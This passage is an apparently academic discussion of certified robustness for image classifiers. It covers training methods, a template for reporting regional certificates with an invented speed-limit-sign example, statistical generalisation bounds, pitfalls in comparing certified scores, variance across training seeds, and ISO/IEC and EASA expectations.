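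Training can also improve a network's explanations without changing what the network relies on. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading clues: a coloured square, a background tied to the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. Constraining the explanations during training improved their match with the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the clues became random. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

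The colour cast was harder to correct because it also affects the object, so no mask can separate the two. A parameterised change of colour would be a better training set in this case. Unlike Heo and colleagues, Dembinsky and colleagues also found that combining all the objectives often did worse than the best single one, so each objective is worth testing separately. They did not test certified training, which bounds the output directly and so cannot succeed merely by improving the explanation.

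Certified training has improved since IBP-Ex, though mostly for the full ε-ball. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes losses that mix the margin under an attack with the margin from interval bounds:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{attack margin} + \alpha\,\text{interval bound}.$$

In the toy network the attack margin is 0.1 and the interval bound is −0.7, so α = 0.25 gives a combined margin of −0.1. A small α preserves more of the network's ordinary accuracy but controls the bounds less tightly, which branch and bound makes up for afterwards. De Palma also trains the network to imitate the internal features of a second network trained only adversarially, which improves both accuracy and certified robustness. Certified networks still lose considerable accuracy on unchanged images. Both the attack and the interval bound can be restricted with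 a mask, and training against this smaller set of changes should reduce that loss.

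## What a regional certificate does and does not guarantee

A regional certificate proves that one network gives the same answer on one image for every change in the perturbation set. People tend to shorten such results to phrases like "73% certified robust to dirt", which leave out almost everything that determines how strong the claim is.

### A template for the claim

The template below is filled in for a speed-limit sign classifier called SignNet. The classifier, the photographs and all the numbers are invented.

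| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Version, checksum, number format | SignNet 3.2, checksum on file, 32-bit weights |
| Images | Number, source, how chosen | 400 daylight photographs, one per sign, drawn at random from one year's recordings |
| Mask | Region, who or what drew it, when | Sign face plus two pixels, drawn by hand before the first verifier run |
| Transformation | Formula, bounds, evidence for the bounds | Dust darkens the whole face by 0 to 30%, and each colour value in the mask may also change by 1/255; the worst of 60 signs photographed before and after cleaning had darkened by 27% |
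| Correct label | Who checked it at the extremes | Three people read the darkest version of 100 signs |
| Data model | Training data, latent region, measured coverage | None |
| Verifier | Version, settings, time limit | α,β-CROWN, settings on file, 10 minutes per image |
| Result | Proved, refuted, undecided, misclassified from the start | 292, 36, 60 and 12 (73%, 9%, 15% and 3%) |
| Revisions | Every change to the set after a run | One, to correct a misaligned mask |
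| Exclusions | Plausible changes outside the set | Mud in patches, stickers, background, blur, rain, night |

For 292 of the 400 photographs, SignNet 3.2 provably gives the correct label under any uniform darkening of the sign face up to 30%, even with one grey level of extra change per colour value.

The network is correct and robust on between 73% and 88% of these photographs, depending on the undecided ones. A counterexample, found for 9% of the photographs, shows only that at least one image in the set breaks the property. The failures may make up half the set or a tiny fraction of it, so 9% is not the rate at which the network fails on dusty signs.

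The exclusions need particular care, because separate certificates for dust and for the background would not cover an image with both dust and a changed background. If people rejected some counterexamples as false positives, the results should list the number of rejections separately.

The percentage of images certified also depends on which images are counted. In the Airbus study, 958 images were provably robust to the largest brightness change. That is 71% of all 1,342 test images, or 87% of the 1,097 left after the team excluded misclassified images and those whose analysis ran out of time.

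### From tested photographs to future ones

The 292 proofs apply only to the sets of images that the verifier checked. A photograph of the next sign the car passes will almost certainly lie outside all of these sets, so any conclusion about future images needs statistics.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, suggest Hoeffding's inequality for this step. If $m$ images are an independent random sample and the network was fixed before anyone drew them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

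$$\text{true share} \;\ge\; \text{measured share} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 400 images and 95% confidence, the last term is 6.1 percentage points. SignNet should therefore be certifiable on at least 67% of future photographs from the same source, using the same mask rule, verifier and time limit. Reducing the last term to one percentage point would take about 15,000 images.

Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so 400 frames from 20 drives may provide little more information than 20 independent images. The inequality also does not cover images from a new camera or from winter if the sample included neither.

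*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) proposes replacing some of the sampling with verified regions where the network is known to make no errors. The gain grows with the share of future images that fall inside these regions, and the method assumes this share is known. For small sets around individual photographs, it is close to zero. The proof also has a gap, since it treats samples inside the regions as adding nothing to the difference between true and measured error, which is correct only if the true error is zero.

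### Comparing certified scores

A smaller perturbation set is easier to prove, so a higher score may come from a weaker claim. Suppose classifier A is the four-pixel classifier from earlier, with a margin of 0.6. Classifier B has the same margin, but each of its four weights has the absolute value 0.9. At ε = 0.17 the smallest margins are:

| | Object free | Whole image free |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.09 | −0.505 |
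| Classifier B | 0.294 | −0.012 |

If one team tries to certify A with the object mask and another tries to certify B on the whole image, A passes and B fails, even though B has the larger margin in both columns.

Two networks can be compared directly if both are verified against the same set of changes to the same images. Even then, each network's robust accuracy is known only as a range, from the share of images certified to the accuracy under attack, because an uncertified image may still be robust. De Palma reports an example on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. An adversarially trained network kept 73.3% accuracy under a strong attack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. For a second network, trained to be verifiable, accuracy under attack was 70.7% and the verifier certified 64.4%. The second network has a much better guarantee, but the first may well be more robust.

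Comparisons can also be valid when one set lies inside the other. A single network's score cannot rise as the set grows. Elboher and colleagues proved 235 runway images robust to noise of 0.05 alone, but only 194 when the brightness could also change by 0.1, and 52 when it could change by 0.5.

Results for two networks tested on different sets can be compared in only one direction. If the verifier proves 70% of the images for the first network on the large set, and finds counterexamples for 40% for the second on the small set, then the first is more robust on the small set. It is robust there for at least 70% of the images, and the second for at most 60%. But if the first scores 90% on the small set and the second 60% on the large set, the results don't show which is more robust. They also don't show this when the two sets only overlap, such as a mask over the sign face and one over the top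 half of the picture.

### When the correct label changes

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If a network is correct and certified on 73% of images from some distribution, its accuracy stays at or above 73% however an attacker changes those images within the set. The proof assumes that the correct label never changes within the set.

This assumption failed in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues described earlier. Of the 100 digits that their automated method altered within ε = 0.4, the certified network gave the original test label for 96 but agreed with people's labels for only 63, well below the proven 87%.

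Networks built for robustness did worse here than an ordinary one. Among the digits that people now read differently, the ordinary network's label matched the human label on 51%, while the labels from five robust networks matched on 8% to 27%. In a separate test, the match rate fell as the ε used in training grew.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in the dataset without defining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. A network that relies on such a feature can resist large changes and still miss the stroke that turns one digit into another. Training networks to handle slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but those trained for large ε still did worse than the ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method at that time had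 improved resistance to label-changing images without losing ordinary robustness.

An ε of 0.4 is far larger than most verifiers can handle on photographs, but much smaller changes may already alter how people label a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10 images. A mask over the object needs more caution than a mask over the background, because changing the object can change its correct label. Letting a few pixels vary independently can turn a 30 into an 80, which the uniform dust in the SignNet example cannot do.

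### Realistic sets or worst-case sets

The case for narrower, realistic sets is that a proof then covers changes that will occur, and a counterexample is an image that the camera might deliver. Often neither is true when the set is an ε-ball.

The opposing view is that attackers don't care whether an image is plausible, so they will attack the pixels that the mask freezes. The object-only certificate for the four-pixel classifier holds for every ε below 0.2, but an attacker can leave the object alone and brighten pixel 4 from 0.5 to 0.75, perhaps by putting a poster behind the sign. The margin then falls to −0.15.

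Mangal and colleagues defend the ε-ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can formally specify which images people would consider similar. A learned model of similarity doesn't solve this, because an attacker could fool the model and the classifier together. This is a good reason not to rely on a learned set for protection against attackers, but it is a weaker objection to a formula for brightness or blur, which is as exact as an ε-ball.

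They also have an argument that doesn't depend on attackers. If meaningless noise changes the answer, the network must be using features unrelated to the object, which is worrying in any application. That makes a small ε-ball a useful diagnostic test even where the noise could never occur.

As a security guarantee, though, the ε-ball has the same weakness as the mask. The whole-image certificate for the four-pixel classifier holds only up to ε = 0.092, so it does not rule out the poster either. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real attackers aren't confined to an ε-ball and often can't control every pixel.

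The right set to verify therefore depends on what causes the change. Realistic sets suit dust, daylight and scanner artefacts, and freezing pixels is justified if those pixels stay the same or a combined query covers their changes. For stickers, the set should be worst-case and include the area around the sign. Someone who uploads a file to a content filter can change every pixel, so no region should be frozen. Even a full ε-ball covers only the subtlest of these attacks.

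### Why an attacked image can have a certificate

A certificate is a lower bound on the distance from the image at the centre of the certified region to the nearest image that the network labels differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to describing it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since it is only a bound and the image at the centre may already be the attacked one.

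In the four-pixel example, the original image has a certified radius of 0.092. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.2 in the worst direction brings the margin to −0.7. The attacked image has the wrong label and a certified radius of 0.7 / 6.5 = 0.108, larger than the original's. Someone who trusted images with larger certificates more would therefore trust the attacked image over the original. Cullen and colleagues also point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label would certify every input.

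Mangal and colleagues describe a run-time check that still helps. If the system certifies each image it receives at radius ε, and an attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label, so the attack did not change the answer. In the example, the attacker went beyond the certified radius, so this reasoning doesn't apply. It also fails for one-way changes such as blur, because a certificate for further blurring of a blurred image does not cover the sharp original.

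An attacker may also measure changes differently from the certificate. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much protection the certificate still gives in that case. Suppose a certificate covers changes up to a Euclidean distance of 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. Changing every value by $t$ moves the image a distance of $388t$, so the certificate covers such changes only up to $t = 0.0013$, a third of a grey level. If only 100 grey pixels can change, the distance is $10t$, and the certificate covers changes up to $t = 0.05$.

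Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can harm security. An attacker who can see them learns where not to search, so they say only trusted users should have access. A published mask has a similar drawback, since it shows which pixels the proof left out. Cullen and colleagues are more worried that people who hear "guaranteed" will drop other protections, which would make certification "security theater".

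Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that partial protection is better than none, but argue that the benefit is lost if users misunderstand the protection. This seems right for certificates sold as proof of security, but they support their point about users by analogy with privacy guarantees and do not measure how people interpret certificates. Their argument is also mainly about wording. They want claims tied to a threat model, a bound and a data distribution, and a completed template provides these.

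### Variation between training runs

A certificate applies only to the weights that were verified, and retraining with a different random seed can change the result greatly. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per property, and repeated the experiment with photographs of the Martian surface with and without frost.

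| Data | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.057 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.057 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.057 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.198 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.198 points |

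The share certified differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst MNIST networks. Their accuracies were similar, as expected, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a fixed accuracy. The share certified also counts timeouts as failures, so some of the spread may come from how hard each network is to verify.

Le and Cao go too far in concluding that the improvements of 2 to 10 points in 11 papers on certified robustness are unconvincing. They trained their own networks without a robustness objective, whereas work on certified robustness usually trains with one. De Palma trained CIFAR-10 networks for verifiability in six runs and reports a certified accuracy of 64.43%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, about a hundredth of the largest MNIST figure.

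Certified training thus seems to remove most of the variation between training runs, at least on that benchmark. With ordinary training, one network's certified share gives little idea of what the next run will produce.

If an engineer trains ten networks and keeps the one with the highest share, the proofs for that network remain valid, but its share is likely to be too high, so the engineer should measure it again on new images. Le and Cao tested whether a network's advantage carries over to other images by splitting the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, the correlation between the scores on the two halves was at least 96.6%. On the Mars photographs, it ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, depending on ε. With only ten networks, these correlations are very uncertain, and the lowest is compatible with values from about −40% to 79%.

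### What ISO/IEC and EASA ask

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It defines a network's domain as the set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the network's environment (ISO/IEC, 2023). For example, a face detector's domain can depend on the size of the face in pixels, the camera angle and how much of the face is visible.

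The standard requires clearly defined attributes. It recommends bounding them in the robustness specification and using training data that represents the data expected in use. For a stability claim, the closest match to robustness here, it requires at least the input range, the output range and the expected property. These clauses set no numerical bound or pass mark, so the 30% limit for dust is the engineer's choice.

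ISO/IEC also notes that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset, while a stability criterion must hold across its whole domain, not just for a set of examples. The 292 SignNet certificates therefore support a claim of stability on 292 small domains, but not for daylight photographs of speed-limit signs in general.

The standard requires networks to be compared on the same task, domain and objective. This is stricter than necessary, since a proof on a larger domain also holds on any smaller domain inside it, but it is a safe rule for anyone who hasn't checked that one domain contains the other. Claims about relevance are a separate kind. For example, a verified explanation could supply evidence on whether the pixels that matter most for recognising a vehicle lie on its wheels.

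Elboher and colleagues report that, as of early 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expected formal verification to become a likely means of showing compliance, both when a network is trained and when it is built into a larger system. EASA also considered the tools limited in the size of network they could handle and the properties they could express. In its AI roadmap, EASA asked for more general guarantees of stability than proofs around individual inputs. A proof over a range of aircraft positions, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark, comes closer to that than certifying a share of photographs, although how well it applies to real flights depends on how closely the image generator matches the real camera.
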